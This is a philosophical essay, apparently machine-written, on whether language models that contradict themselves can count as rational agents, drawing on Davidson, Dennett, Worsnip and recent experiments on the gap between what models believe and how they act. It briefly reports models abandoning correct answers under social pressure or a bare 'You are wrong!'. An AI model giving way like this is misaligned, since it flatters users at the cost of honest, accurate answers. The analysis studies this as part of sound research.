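# Whether an artificial system that cannot revise itself coherently can be a rational agent

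## The claim and the senses of rationality it relies on

A rational agent is, roughly, something that acts sensibly on the information it has in pursuit of its aims. Many of the economists, philosophers and computer scientists who use the notion tie it to coherence, meaning that an agent's beliefs, preferences and intentions should fit together, and that the agent should change some of them when they clash. Language models are neural networks that developers train to continue text and then, usually, to answer questions, reason and use tools. They do much of what people expect of an agent, but they also contradict themselves and sometimes leave the contradictions unresolved. Some conclude from this that they are not rational agents at all.

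*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) describes conversations from October 2025 in which a user told Gemini and DeepSeek Reasoner that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. Both models answered that this was false. The user then talked for a while about friendship and the trust that friends owe each other, after which the models said that Barcelona is the capital. Suppose the user then quotes a model's two statements side by side and asks which one stands, and the model replies that both do.

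Some such pairs do not conflict. If the second statement had been about Catalonia, for example, both could be true, because Barcelona is the capital of Catalonia. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), which explains how to mark faults in models' answers, therefore counts two claims as a contradiction only if they concern the same thing under the same conditions, cannot both be true, and both remain in force because the response doesn't settle on one. The Barcelona case meets these conditions by stipulation. It also assumes nothing about minds, since it requires only that the model "endorse" both statements, which for Sokol and colleagues means that its output presents them as true.

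### The argument

Set out in steps, the reasoning from such a case to the verdict runs as follows.

1. A rational agent keeps its attitudes coherent by revising them when they conflict.
2. This system does not.
3. So this system is not a rational agent.

"Attitudes" covers beliefs, preferences, intentions and credences, which are degrees of belief from 0 to 1. Attitudes are coherent when they fit together. The simplest form of coherence is consistency. A set of beliefs is consistent if they could all be true together.

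*LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* comes close to this argument. Goldstein argues that a system that picks its next word by probability will inevitably make forecasts that break the laws of probability and choices that run in a circle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. This "raises doubts about how agential they can become". Those doubts depend mostly on a further assumption, which Goldstein takes from a tradition in philosophy: that nothing has beliefs and desires without some baseline of coherence. The paper's title rules out only *ideal* rationality for language models, a standard people fall short of every day.

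### Four readings of the first premise

The argument is valid so long as "keeps its attitudes coherent" means one thing throughout. It can mean at least four.

Taken strictly, the phrase means that all the agent's current attitudes fit together. A single conflict between them, however well hidden, then disqualifies the agent. But some conflicts can be found only through a long proof, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) reports doubts about whether missing one of these even makes a thinker irrational, let alone disqualifies it as an agent.

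A weaker sense of rationality allows an agent to contradict itself, provided that it *tends* to correct the contradiction. *AbductionBench* (2026), a test of how models reason towards explanations, uses a standard of this kind. Under its marking instructions, a contradiction in a chain of reasoning is unresolved only if the model never goes back to acknowledge or correct it. If a model writes that the car's battery is flat, writes two lines later that the headlights work, and then takes back the first remark, this counts as backtracking and is not marked as a fault. *AGM-Bench* also tests a tendency. It checks whether models' conclusions follow postulates from AGM, the standard formal theory of how a body of beliefs should change (named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson), when new and possibly contradictory information arrives. It calls this a test of whether models revise their beliefs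 rationally, so it uses something like premise 1 as the measure of rationality.

On a third reading, premise 1 requires that the agent be able to recognise a conflict among its own attitudes as a reason to revise them. This differs from tending to restore consistency. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, describes BeliefBank, a system that stores a model's answers in a separate memory and hands them to a solver, a program that flips the answers that clash with the rest. The system as a whole tends to restore consistency, but it is hard to find anything in it that treats the clash as a reason to do so. People can have the ability without the tendency, as when a man sees that two of his convictions conflict but is too proud to give up either.

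Finally, the premise may state only a norm, that a rational agent *ought* to be coherent, much as a person who has made a promise ought to keep it. A person who breaks a promise is still bound by promises, and on this reading an agent that stays incoherent is still an agent.

### Irrational or arational

The conclusion is ambiguous too. "Not a rational agent" may mean that the system is *irrational* (standards of rationality apply to it and it fails them) or *arational* (the standards do not apply to it). *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a person who has contradictory beliefs, who is irrational, and a toaster, which is arational. A system cannot be both, so anyone who calls the Barcelona model irrational has already granted that it is the sort of thing that can have incoherent beliefs.

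The verdict depends on how premise 1 is read. If coherence is only something an agent ought to have, then the model has broken a rule that applies to it, which makes it irrational rather than arational. To support the more drastic verdict, "arational", premise 1 has to mean that some sort of coherence is part of having attitudes at all. Complete coherence at every moment is far too strong a requirement, since people who double-book an afternoon still have attitudes. A tendency to revise incoherent attitudes is a better candidate, and so is the ability to see a reason to revise them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal along these lines by the philosopher Alex Worsnip. Suppose a woman intends to go shopping today, believes that she must get on her bike now to do so, and does not intend to get on it. If she is fully aware of all this and has no disposition to change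 any of it, then arguably she does not really intend to go shopping.

The drastic verdict that the model has no attitudes creates a problem for premise 2. If the model has no attitudes, it has no conflicting ones, and the user compared only two strings of words. The argument then has to be a reductio, in which we suppose that the outputs express beliefs, observe that nothing disposes the system to give either one up, and reject the supposition. This is a respectable form of argument, but it depends on the claim that belief requires such a disposition.

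### Kinds of coherence and kinds of failure

Everything so far concerns *structural* rationality, the fitting together of attitudes whatever the evidence for them may be. One of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples is a person who believes that they are a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that they have overcooked the eggs. *Substantive* rationality is a matter of responding correctly to the evidence and reasons one has. A believer in astrology may have beautifully coherent attitudes and still fail at it. An outsider can spot a structural failure without knowing who is right: nobody needs a view on taxation to see that something has gone wrong with a man who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and that income taxes are legitimate. For the same reason the demand for coherence, on one common view of it, leaves open which attitude should go. The Barcelona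 model could restore consistency by settling on Barcelona. It would then be consistent, and wrong about Spain. (Philosophers dispute whether structural rationality is a basic kind of rationality or follows from the substantive kind.)

Premise 1 also involves keeping attitudes coherent *by revising them*, and revision takes time. *Synchronic* requirements concern the attitudes an agent has at one time. Someone who believes both that Paris is in France and that it is not breaks one of these. *Diachronic* requirements concern how attitudes at different times relate. Someone who forms an intention and drops it an hour later for no reason has arguably broken one of these, even though their attitudes never clashed at any one time. Changing one's mind is not itself a contradiction. The model's fault about Barcelona is synchronic because the model keeps both statements. If it had withdrawn the first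 when it made the second, the only remaining complaint would be the diachronic one that an appeal to friendship is no reason to change one's view of Spanish geography. The two kinds of fault are harder to tell apart when the conflicting answers come from different questions. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* cites a case in which Llama 2 70B, an older model, answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether an albatross is not an organism. Nothing in such a model changes between one question and the next, which is a reason to call the conflict synchronic.

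A system's *capacity*, what it can do, also differs from its *performance*, what it does on a given occasion. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) gave models tax problems that contained contradictory statements. While solving them, the four most accurate models declined to answer in 0 to 15 per cent of cases, and mostly computed a figure as though the conflicting statement were not there. When asked to verify the input instead, the same four models flagged 75 to 83 per cent of the contradictions. Models did abstain on 27 to 92 per cent of problems that lacked a necessary fact, so a general reluctance to abstain does not explain the gap. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) found a similar gap when instructions asked a model to adopt two incompatible personas. When the model was asked whether the personas were compatible, 33 per cent of responses stated the incompatibility outright, compared with 7 per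 cent during an ordinary task.

In both experiments the contradiction was in the material, not among the model's own statements. The figures therefore show that a model can spot a contradiction, but not that it can treat its own contradiction as a reason to revise. They also show that a model's failure to mention a contradiction is weak evidence that it cannot detect one. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) makes the general point that a model may succeed at a task by exploiting shallow regularities, and may fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

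### Doing well and thinking well

In artificial intelligence, "rational agent" often has a meaning that most of the discussion above does not affect. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) surveys the field's uses of the term and finds no definition that serves every purpose. A standard starting point is the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which separates reasoning from behaviour, and likeness to humans from likeness to an ideal. In this scheme, an agent behaves rationally if it acts so as to achieve the best outcome, or the best expected outcome. Correct inference is only one way to do this. A learning system that explores by taking random actions looks irrational at each step, but may collect more reward in the end as a result. Because agents seldom have enough computing power to choose perfectly, Russell and Norvig also describe *bounded optimality*,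 which an agent has if it does at least as well as any other agent could with the same computing resources. Such an agent might well leave a contradiction alone if tracking it down would harm its performance more than the contradiction does.

Hofweber and colleagues call this outcome-centred sense "deflationary", because it makes "rational" little more than a term of approval for a system that works. They contrast it with a "representational" sense, which concerns whether behaviour arises in the proper way from inner states, such as beliefs, that represent the world.

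Premise 1 has a different status under each sense of rationality. Suppose that the Barcelona model works for a travel agency and sends everyone who wants to visit the Spanish capital to Madrid. By the textbook standard it is doing fine, and its contradictory statements matter only if they lead to worse results. Premise 1 is then an empirical prediction that incoherent agents do worse. In the representational sense, a contradiction between beliefs counts against the agent by itself. The argument needs this second sense, unless it can be proved that incoherence must make an agent worse off. Goldstein aims to prove this by arguing that language models will accept series of bets and trades that guarantee a loss.

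### How language models come to contradict themselves

Premise 2 is a factual claim, and standing by both statements is only one way a model can respond to a challenge. *Certainty robustness* (2026) tested how models responded when told "You are wrong!" after answering. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 131 correct answers to 49, while Gemini 3 Pro went from 169 to 166. Giving way like this removes the conflict but makes the answers worse, so it improves structural rationality at the expense of substantive rationality. Results differ with other kinds of challenge. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), Claude kept most of its correct answers and corrected about a quarter of its wrong ones, whereas GPT largely kept its original answers. In *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI*, Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025)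 told four chatbots that they had given the opposite answer to the same question in other chats. None stood by both answers, but ChatGPT and Claude corrected themselves one way in some chats and the other way in others, so their corrections were also inconsistent.

Much of this is explained by how these systems work. Developers first *pretrain* a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that set the strength of connections in the network, until it predicts well which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next in a very large body of text. Millière and Buckner describe the resulting model as able to continue text plausibly but unable to follow instructions reliably. Further training on examples of good replies and on human rankings of replies makes it conversational and more likely to give helpful, honest and harmless answers. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for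 each possible next token. The software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Because of this random selection, called *sampling*, the same question can get different answers. Mizumoto and colleagues asked GPT-4o a hundred times, in English, whether a person who has gained the ability to sing well by artificial means, without any training, knows how to sing. With the setting that controls randomness at 1.0, it answered "yes" 26 times. The model works only from its *context window*, the text it can process at once, and in a chat the software feeds the whole conversation back in at every turn. The weights do not change during the conversation, so any revision happens in the text and is absent from the next conversation unless a separate memory carries the text over.

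## Whether incoherent states can count as beliefs and goals

Calling a self-contradicting system arational, rather than just a poor reasoner, requires a reason to think that incoherence can leave it without beliefs or goals. The philosopher Donald Davidson gave the best-known reason in the essays collected as *Problems of Rationality* (2004), where he argues that a mind must be largely rational to have beliefs or desires at all. On his view, a system whose states conflicted badly enough would have neither beliefs nor goals.

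### Davidson's argument

The argument begins with an interpreter trying to understand a stranger. The interpreter can observe what the stranger does and what sounds they make in which circumstances, but must work out their beliefs, their desires and the meanings of their words all at once. Davidson compares this to having more unknowns than equations. The only way to start is to assume that the stranger is much like oneself, living among the same solid objects, wanting warmth and security, and preferring not to be in pain. The interpreter then gives up parts of this assumption as evidence comes in. Philosophers call the starting assumption the *principle of charity*, and Davidson's first premise is that nobody can attribute attitudes without it.

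Many readers have taken this to mean that we must see others as believing the truth and pursuing the good. Alex Worsnip, in *What is (in)coherence?*, doubts that Davidson meant so much. In Worsnip's example, Tim wants a beer and walks to the fridge, so we conclude that he believes there is beer in it. We are assuming that his attitudes fit together, because his walk would make no sense if he thought the only beer was in the garage. But we need not assume that he ought to be drinking beer (he may be missing a child support hearing) or that he has good evidence about the fridge. On this version, charity requires us to assume that people are structurally rational, but not that they are substantively rational.

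Davidson's second premise is that a belief's identity depends partly on its causal links to things in the world and partly on its place in a pattern of other attitudes. Someone who thinks that a piece of ice is melting must have many true beliefs about ice, for instance that it is cold and turns to water. A belief that it is about to rain must tend to make a person who wants to stay dry take precautions, such as carrying an umbrella.

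The last premise is that incoherence breaks these connections. Suppose a woman says it is about to rain, leaves her umbrella at home although she hates getting wet, lays out a picnic on the lawn, and denies that rain is water. Each oddity makes it less clear what her remark about rain expressed. Davidson treats this as a matter of degree. We can easily describe a small lapse in someone who otherwise makes sense, but when the lapses are large, we can no longer tell which attitudes the person has. Davidson concludes that rationality "is a condition of having thoughts at all".

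This reasoning has a gap, because the first premise is about interpreters and the conclusion is about minds. Perhaps a creature could have beliefs that no interpreter could work out. The second premise partly closes the gap, since it is about beliefs themselves. As Marcia Cavell explains in her introduction to the essays, Davidson also held that we have no other concept of what beliefs and desires are "really" like against which to check the best interpretation. Anyone who thinks we do have one can accept everything Davidson writes about interpreters and still reject the conclusion.

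### Irrationality against a rational background

Davidson did not think that people are always rational, and one of his examples of irrationality comes from his own life. Coming home from work at Princeton one afternoon, he walked into the house next door by mistake. When his neighbour's wife offered him a drink, he thought it kind of her to do so in his own house. He noticed the furniture had moved and supposed his wife had rearranged it. He only slowly realized that the whole room was a mirror image of his own.

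We can understand this error because nearly everything else in Davidson's mind was in order, including his wish to make the evidence fit. He still counts it as inner inconsistency, because he believed, like everyone else, that a person who keeps having to invent strange explanations should consider a different hypothesis, and he had not done so. In Davidson's view, irrationality is a conflict with the agent's own other beliefs and principles, so no single belief is irrational by itself. Only an agent who mostly follows those principles can be irrational. There is no definite list of these principles, and no fixed number of violations at which an agent stops having a mind.

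Self-deception is harder to describe. A man's belief that he is going bald may cause him to dwell on every sign that he is not, until he also believes that he is not. Davidson allows that someone can believe a proposition and also believe its negation, but not that anyone can knowingly believe the plain contradiction that combines them. To explain how the man keeps his two beliefs apart, Davidson divides the mind into parts, each with its own rational structure, though the parts need not be little agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives an illustration with two people. I grow a beautiful flower because I want you to come into my garden, and you develop a craving to see it. My desire caused your craving without being a reason for it. Davidson suggests that one attitude can affect another in the same way within a single mind, and that wherever this happens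 there is a boundary between parts.

These divisions are useful as well as troublesome. When people try to change a desire they disapprove of, their reason comes from values outside that desire. Davidson therefore thinks that a theory that rules out irrationality would also rule out self-criticism and self-improvement.

The model that maintains both of its statements about Barcelona has come close to asserting a plain contradiction, and on Davidson's view an interpreter who attributes belief in that contradiction has made a mistake. But this rules out only that one attribution. If the model's other answers about Spain, capitals and cities fit together, the contradiction is a small exception in a largely coherent set of answers. Concluding that the model has no beliefs at all would require incoherence nearly everywhere, which one exchange can't establish.

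Davidson had a separate doubt about thinking machines that has little to do with consistency. Alan Turing had proposed that a computer thinks if a questioner cannot tell its typed answers from a person's. Davidson objected that typed answers do not show whether the words mean anything to the computer, because that depends on a history of dealings with other speakers and things in the world. Even a perfectly coherent chatbot might lack that history.

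### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett reached a more permissive view from a similar starting point. He pointed out that one can predict what a chess computer will do from its physics or from how it was designed to work, but that it is usually easiest to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and to ask what the best move is. Dennett called this last method the *intentional stance*. One treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will do what serves those wants given those beliefs. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in quantity has beliefs and desires, and no further fact about its insides is needed.

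Incoherence matters here because it stops us from using a system's beliefs and goals to predict what it will do. If we attribute to a chess program equally strong desires to win and to lose, we cannot predict its next move from those desires and have to look at its design instead. The Barcelona model's change of answer may be a similar case, since we could predict it better from the fact that human raters rewarded agreeable replies in training than from any belief about Spain. The intentional stance might still work well for the same model's answers about train times.

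In 2025, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman proposed a version of *interpretationism* with language models in mind. On this version, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions "sufficiently well". Smolin and Wilder (2026) quote and build on this criterion in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. The criterion gives a model's reports about its own beliefs no special authority, because it judges an attribution by how well it predicts actions. It applies to each attribution separately, so one can fail while another succeeds. It does not specify how good the predictions must be.

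### Belief as a disposition to revise

Davidson and Dennett both require enough rationality overall, whereas Worsnip ties each attitude to a particular disposition. On this account, a set of attitudes is incoherent if it is in the nature of those attitudes that anyone who holds them all is disposed to give up at least one *under conditions of full transparency*. Under these conditions, the person knows and consciously believes that they have the attitudes, without self-deception or a divided mind. They do not have to notice that the attitudes break any rule.

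Worsnip's examples include goals as well as beliefs. In one, a philosopher is deciding how to spend Saturday. He prefers working on an article to volunteering at a homeless shelter, because the article matters and he can stay in his pyjamas. He prefers volunteering to watching television, because choosing television over the homeless seems callous. And he prefers television to the article, because he is tired. He can keep these preferences as long as he compares the options two at a time, but with all three vividly in mind he will feel pressure to change one. Worsnip argues that if he felt no such pressure, they would be only partial desires, not his preferences all things considered. So when someone seems calmly and openly incoherent, either they do not fully see their own attitudes or one of the attitudes is weaker than it appears, such as a wish rather than an intention or a supposition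 rather than a belief.

On this view, belief depends on self-revision, not on actual consistency. A person can hold two contradictory beliefs for forty years, and both are real beliefs as long as he would drop one if he noticed the conflict. The number of contradictions does not matter either. If he could recognize a contradiction and feel no inclination to change, that would cast doubt on whether he believed those two things, but not on his other beliefs.

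The imagined Barcelona exchange is close to such a test, because the user shows the model both statements. Real models tend to do better. In the experiments by Mizumoto and colleagues, no chatbot stood by both answers after learning that they were opposites, which is how a believer would behave on Worsnip's account. This is weak evidence, though, because a model that gives in to every objection will also give in to this one. The disposition Worsnip describes is a response to a conflict among one's own attitudes, rather than to someone else's objection.

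Wooram Lee holds a stronger view in *The Real Myth of Coherence* (2020). Lee calls an attitude *activated* when the person is using it in reasoning or action, consciously or not. An activated belief settles for the person what is true, and an activated intention settles what to do. Lee argues that activated beliefs and intentions therefore always cohere, since an attitude that settled nothing would not be a belief or an intention. Lee also argues that calling someone irrational is a personal criticism, like blame, and that people are not necessarily open to it for a clash between attitudes they are not using. If both points are right, nobody ever breaks a requirement of coherence while being subject to it. The requirements then describe how belief and intention work, and structural irrationality is impossible. The contradictory model could still be substantively irrational, for treating friendship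 as evidence about geography. Lee presents the argument as conditional on the link between irrationality and personal criticism, so it will not persuade a reader who thinks of irrationality as a mere malfunction.

### Weak will and true contradictions

People who act against their own judgement are a problem for any such account. A woman may sincerely believe she ought to give most of her income to charity, see clearly that she does not intend to, and carry on as before. Philosophers call this *akrasia*, or weakness of will. Most of us would say that she has the belief and that there is something irrational about her.

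Worsnip considers denying that she really believes she ought to give, or denying that she is incoherent, but finds both too drastic. Worsnip instead proposes that incoherence comes in degrees. With some combinations, such as believing something while believing that one has no adequate evidence for it, the disposition to revise is so strong that nothing can block it. In akrasia the disposition is weaker, and tiredness or greed may block it. This is plausible about people, but it weakens the case against machines. If a disposition can be present but blocked, a system's failure to revise on one occasion does not show that it lacks the attitude. One would have to show that it has no tendency to revise across many occasions and ways of presenting the conflict.

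Dialetheists, who believe that some contradictions are true, are a harder case. Their favourite example is the sentence "This sentence is false", which seems to be false if it is true and true if it is false. Some conclude that it is both, and hold this view in full awareness after years of thought. Worsnip finds it hard to make sense of anyone believing both a proposition and its negation in full awareness, however often they profess it, and notes that every substantial theory of belief must sometimes overrule what people say they believe. Readers who do find the dialetheist easy to understand should instead conclude that the dialetheist is not incoherent, and that the ban on contradictory beliefs has exceptions.

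The fallback protects the theory because any apparent counterexample can now be handled by reclassifying either the attitude or the requirement. But we can then no longer use the theory to say in advance which combinations rule out belief. We can still sensibly distinguish the dialetheist from the Barcelona model. Dialetheists typically adopt a logic in which a contradiction does not imply everything, accept contradictions only where they think an argument requires it, and revise their other beliefs in the ordinary way. A dialetheist who said that Barcelona is the capital of Spain and then denied it would take back one of the statements.

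### Belief without much coherence

Stephen Stich objected that we routinely attribute irrational beliefs without difficulty. In one of his examples, a boy selling lemonade at 12 cents a glass takes a quarter and hands back 11 cents. We see at once that he has made a mistake. Dennett replied that there may be no fact about which mistake he made, such as thinking that 25 minus 12 is 11 or that the coins in his hand add up to 13. Davidson's account easily accommodates this case, since everything else about the sale makes sense.

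Stich's positive suggestion is more of a challenge. He suggests that we understand others by how similar they are to us, bad habits of thought included, and not by how rational they are. This would change how we should judge language models. A wrong sum would count little against a model, because people make the same mistake. Llama 2 answered "true" to both "an albatross is an organism" and its denial, and this would count against it much more, though logically the error is no stranger than many human ones.

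Systems made of separate modules raise another problem. After brain damage, a patient known as D.F. could not report the angle of a slot but could post a card through it correctly. Some part of her visual system seems to have had accurate information about the slot, even though her reports did not fit her movements. Davidson could draw a boundary between that part and the part that produced her reports. But if we may draw a new boundary wherever rational connections fail, charity limits incoherence only within each part, and the mind as a whole can contain any amount of it.

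Realists deny that a state's content depends on overall coherence. Goldstein and Levinstein survey several realist theories in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* and apply them to language models. In *informational* and *causal* theories, roughly, a state represents what it carries information about or what causes it. In *structural* theories, inner states represent things in the world because the relations among the states resemble the relations among the things, as with a map. In *teleosemantic* theories, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. If a car has two fuel gauges, one reading full and the other empty, each still represents the level in the tank despite their disagreement.

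A fuel gauge, however, has no beliefs, because it does not use its reading together with other states to guide what it does. For this reason, Goldstein and Levinstein look at a model's dispositions to act as well as its representations. On a realist view, it is therefore easier to show that an incoherent system has representations with content than that it has beliefs. If belief requires a representation that guides action, the system's representations must still fit its actions to some degree, though this is a much weaker condition than consistency among all its beliefs. Several recent experiments measure this fit in language models.

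### Whether models act on the beliefs they report

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked for a model's confidence in an answer, or read it off the probabilities the model gave to possible replies, and then gave the model a chance to act. As a warm-up, the models had $100 to bet on a fair coin in a market that priced heads at 25 or 75 per cent. All but Gemma 2 9B always chose the favourable side, so most of them understood the task. The researchers then used real forecasting questions that had opened after the models' training data ended. No model bet on the side its own confidence favoured in more than 79 per cent of cases, and the GPT models bet against that side more often than not.

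The betting prompt included the market's price, which is evidence about the outcome and could justify revising a forecast, but this does not explain the direction of the bets. A forecaster who thinks an event 80 per cent likely, sees a price of 50, and moves down to 65 should still bet on the event, because 65 is still above the price.

The gap was smaller in the other tasks. When models could use a search tool for trivia answers they were unsure of, they tended to search more when their confidence was low, but the correlation was close to zero for some combinations of model and measure. When told that an answer was wrong, models were moderately more willing to defend it if they had been confident in it. A model is well *calibrated* if, for example, it is right about 70 per cent of the time when its stated confidence is 70 per cent. Better calibrated models used the search tool more consistently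 (the correlation was 0.46 or 0.69, depending on how the researchers measured confidence), but two of the four correlations for betting were negative, and the average over all the tasks was only 0.17. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) points out that a model may be well calibrated without acting consistently with its beliefs, or the reverse. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found a similar failure when wrong answers carried a penalty. The models' stated confidence was informative enough to show when to abstain, but they mostly kept answering and lost heavily.

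By Goldstein and Lederman's criterion, the betting results are evidence against the hypothesis that the models believe what they report and bet rationally on it, but they do not show that the models have no beliefs. When Pal and colleagues changed the goal of the bet from maximising money to maximising its logarithm, which rewards caution, the directions of a model's bets under the two goals had a correlation of about 90 per cent. Because the behaviour was regular, attributing other beliefs or goals to the model might predict it.

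Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, looked for a test that does not presuppose what the model wants. They gave GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout four kinds of medical case: heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. In one conversation the model reported the probability that the patient had the condition. In another, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred. The researchers then asked whether some nearly rational agent could hold the reported probability as its real belief and act as the model did. Their nearly rational agent chooses its probabilities of acting, *q*, so as to maximise expected utility minus a cost *C*(*q*), which allows for noise and habit. They proved that, apart from a technicality about *C*, such an agent exists exactly when two conditions hold:

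- *Sufficiency.* Once we know the reported probability *p*, the action *A* carries no further information about the patient's true state *θ* (in symbols, *A* ⊥ *θ* | *p*). If it does, the model knows something that it left out of its report.
- *Monotonicity.* As *p* rises, choices shift towards the actions that are worth relatively more if the patient is ill.

All sixteen combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test, though often narrowly. Adding the action to the reported probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's state by about 5 per cent on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning, and by 15 per cent for Llama. Monotonicity held strictly in nine combinations, and only one, Llama on fever, clearly violated it. By this criterion, the hypothesis that a model believes roughly what it reports does fairly well for the stronger models but badly for Llama on several tasks.

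Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the reported probabilities obeyed the laws of probability. For example, a patient's overall risk should equal the average of the risks for each value of another attribute, weighted by how likely each value is. The models broke this rule by wide margins, and those that did best on the decision tests did not reliably follow it more closely. A system's beliefs can evidently predict its actions quite well even when they are inconsistent with one another. This counts against the argument that a system with inconsistent beliefs has no beliefs because such beliefs could not predict its actions.

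### Whether one belief can explain many actions

Smolin and Wilder dropped the assumption that a model's report is its belief. They inferred the belief from behaviour instead, as an interpreter would. For each of 500 cases in each of three areas (screening for kidney disease, working out who is lying in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments), nine models answered sixteen different prompts. Some prompts asked for a probability, some asked for a plain decision, and some specified bets, costs of error or thresholds for acting. The hypothesis was that a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all sixteen answers. For each yes-or-no decision *j*, the probability of acting had to follow the equation

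logit Pr(act) = *α*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ · logit(*z*), with *β*ⱼ > 0,

where logit(*x*) is the logarithm of *x*/(1 − *x*). The restriction matters, because with no limit on how *z* relates to actions, one number could encode any behaviour at all. Here a stronger belief always has to make the action more likely.

The researchers estimated *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They remained accurate for kinds of prompt and subject areas that were not used to fit the equation. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Their thresholds for acting also shifted when the same problem was presented as a bet, but this effect was largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model shown in that comparison. Asking the best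 models for a probability recovered more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of *z*.

This is the strongest support so far for attributing beliefs to language models on Goldstein and Lederman's criterion, and it suggests that the results of Pal and colleagues partly reflect the age and size of the models they tested. However, the two studies used different tasks, and Smolin and Wilder's problems were single decisions about yes-or-no questions. Most of Smolin and Wilder's prompts also gave the model a goal by stating the payoffs or the threshold, so their experiment provides much more evidence about the model's beliefs than about any goals of its own.

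### Beliefs and goals in a grid world

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to estimate the beliefs and goals of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, as it moved through a nine-by-nine text grid where it had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. They estimated its beliefs with *probes*, small classifiers trained to read its position and the state of the key and door from the network's internal activity. They estimated its goals by *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers the values that would make the observed choices sensible. The *belief-action gap* is the difference in expected value between the best move and the move the model made, given the estimated beliefs and values. Over 3,194 moves, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 when it could first reason in text.

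More accurate beliefs do not explain the improvement. Before the model reasoned, the probes correctly identified whether it had the key in every new state tested. After it reasoned, they did so in only 89.5 per cent, and they also became less accurate at locating the model on the grid. For a realist, the activity before reasoning is a good candidate for representation that does not guide action, since the information was present but the model's moves did not follow from it. The researchers warn that being able to read information out of a network does not show that the network uses it.

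The size of the gap should be treated with caution because it depends on how accurately the goals were estimated. The inferred values predicted 29 per cent of new moves before reasoning and 45 per cent after, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four directions. So on Goldstein and Lederman's criterion, this set of beliefs and desires fails before reasoning and does only moderately well afterwards. A simpler and perhaps better attribution is that the model wants to reach the goal and mostly knows the way. When the researchers interrupted the reasoning and forced a choice, the model favoured a move on a best route to the goal 76.7 per cent of the time, as one would expect of such an agent. However, a position can have more than one best move, which makes this figure easier to reach by chance.

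In three cases that the researchers describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a certain direction and then walked into it. These cases resemble that of the woman who expects rain and leaves her umbrella behind, except that the model answered the question about the wall and chose its move in separate runs, so it never had its report in view when it moved. Pal and colleagues and Yamin and colleagues also asked for beliefs and actions separately. Their results are evidence about whether a model's attitudes fit together well enough to predict what it does. To test for the disposition that Worsnip describes, an experimenter would have to show the model its report and its chosen move together and see whether it changed either.

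## When a trained system is held to a standard of consistency

Even if a language model has inner states that represent the world and guide its actions, whether inconsistency among them is a fault seems to depend on what they are for. A novelist's notebook may contain two incompatible endings to the same story without needing correction, but two incompatible accounts in a witness's statement would be a serious fault, because a witness has to tell the truth and the accounts cannot both be true. Hofweber and colleagues use this idea to argue that models trained only on text are arational, while models further trained in truthfulness can be rational or irrational.

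### From truth to consistency

Hofweber and colleagues assume that a model's inner states represent the world, and ask whether any of them are beliefs. A woman who is not a head chef makes no mistake by imagining that she is one. If she believes it, her belief is defective, even if it gives her confidence in the kitchen. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that truth is the *standard of correctness* for belief, meaning that being false is enough to make a belief defective. A state that isn't held to this standard, such as imagining, is not a belief.

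A model that has only been pretrained has the task of predicting its training text, and its inner states are correct if they help with this task. They may include a detailed picture of the world, since this helps predict what people write. But if a simpler, false picture predicted the text better, the false picture would be the correct one for the model to have. Truth is at best a means to prediction, so on this argument the model has no beliefs. There is also no reason to require it to be consistent, because the text it learns from is full of contradictions, unlike the world that people learn from. A model that continued an astrologer's blog with sound astronomy would have learned the text badly.

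Further training can change the standard. If human raters reward truthful replies, the training selects inner states partly because they contribute to true answers. Truth then becomes part of what those states are for, and they can be beliefs. Inconsistent beliefs cannot all be true, so at least one of them must be defective, and consistency becomes a standard for the model too. Connecting a camera to the model in the right way might have the same effect, and so might training it on text that developers chose because it was true, though text that merely happened to be true would not be enough.

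On this account, the chatbot that stands by both statements about Barcelona is irrational if its training rewarded truthfulness. But the account also implies that consistency matters only because truth matters.

### Whether training can supply the standard

Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that raters can reward only what they believe to be true. Others doubt that such training changes what a model does. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, describes a model as answering only one kind of question, how a fragment of text might continue, even after fine-tuning. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects to theories that base a state's content on what it was selected for. These theories gained their credibility from the case of animals that had to feed and flee, and Cojocariu argues that they are no longer convincing when selection favours adequate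 language.

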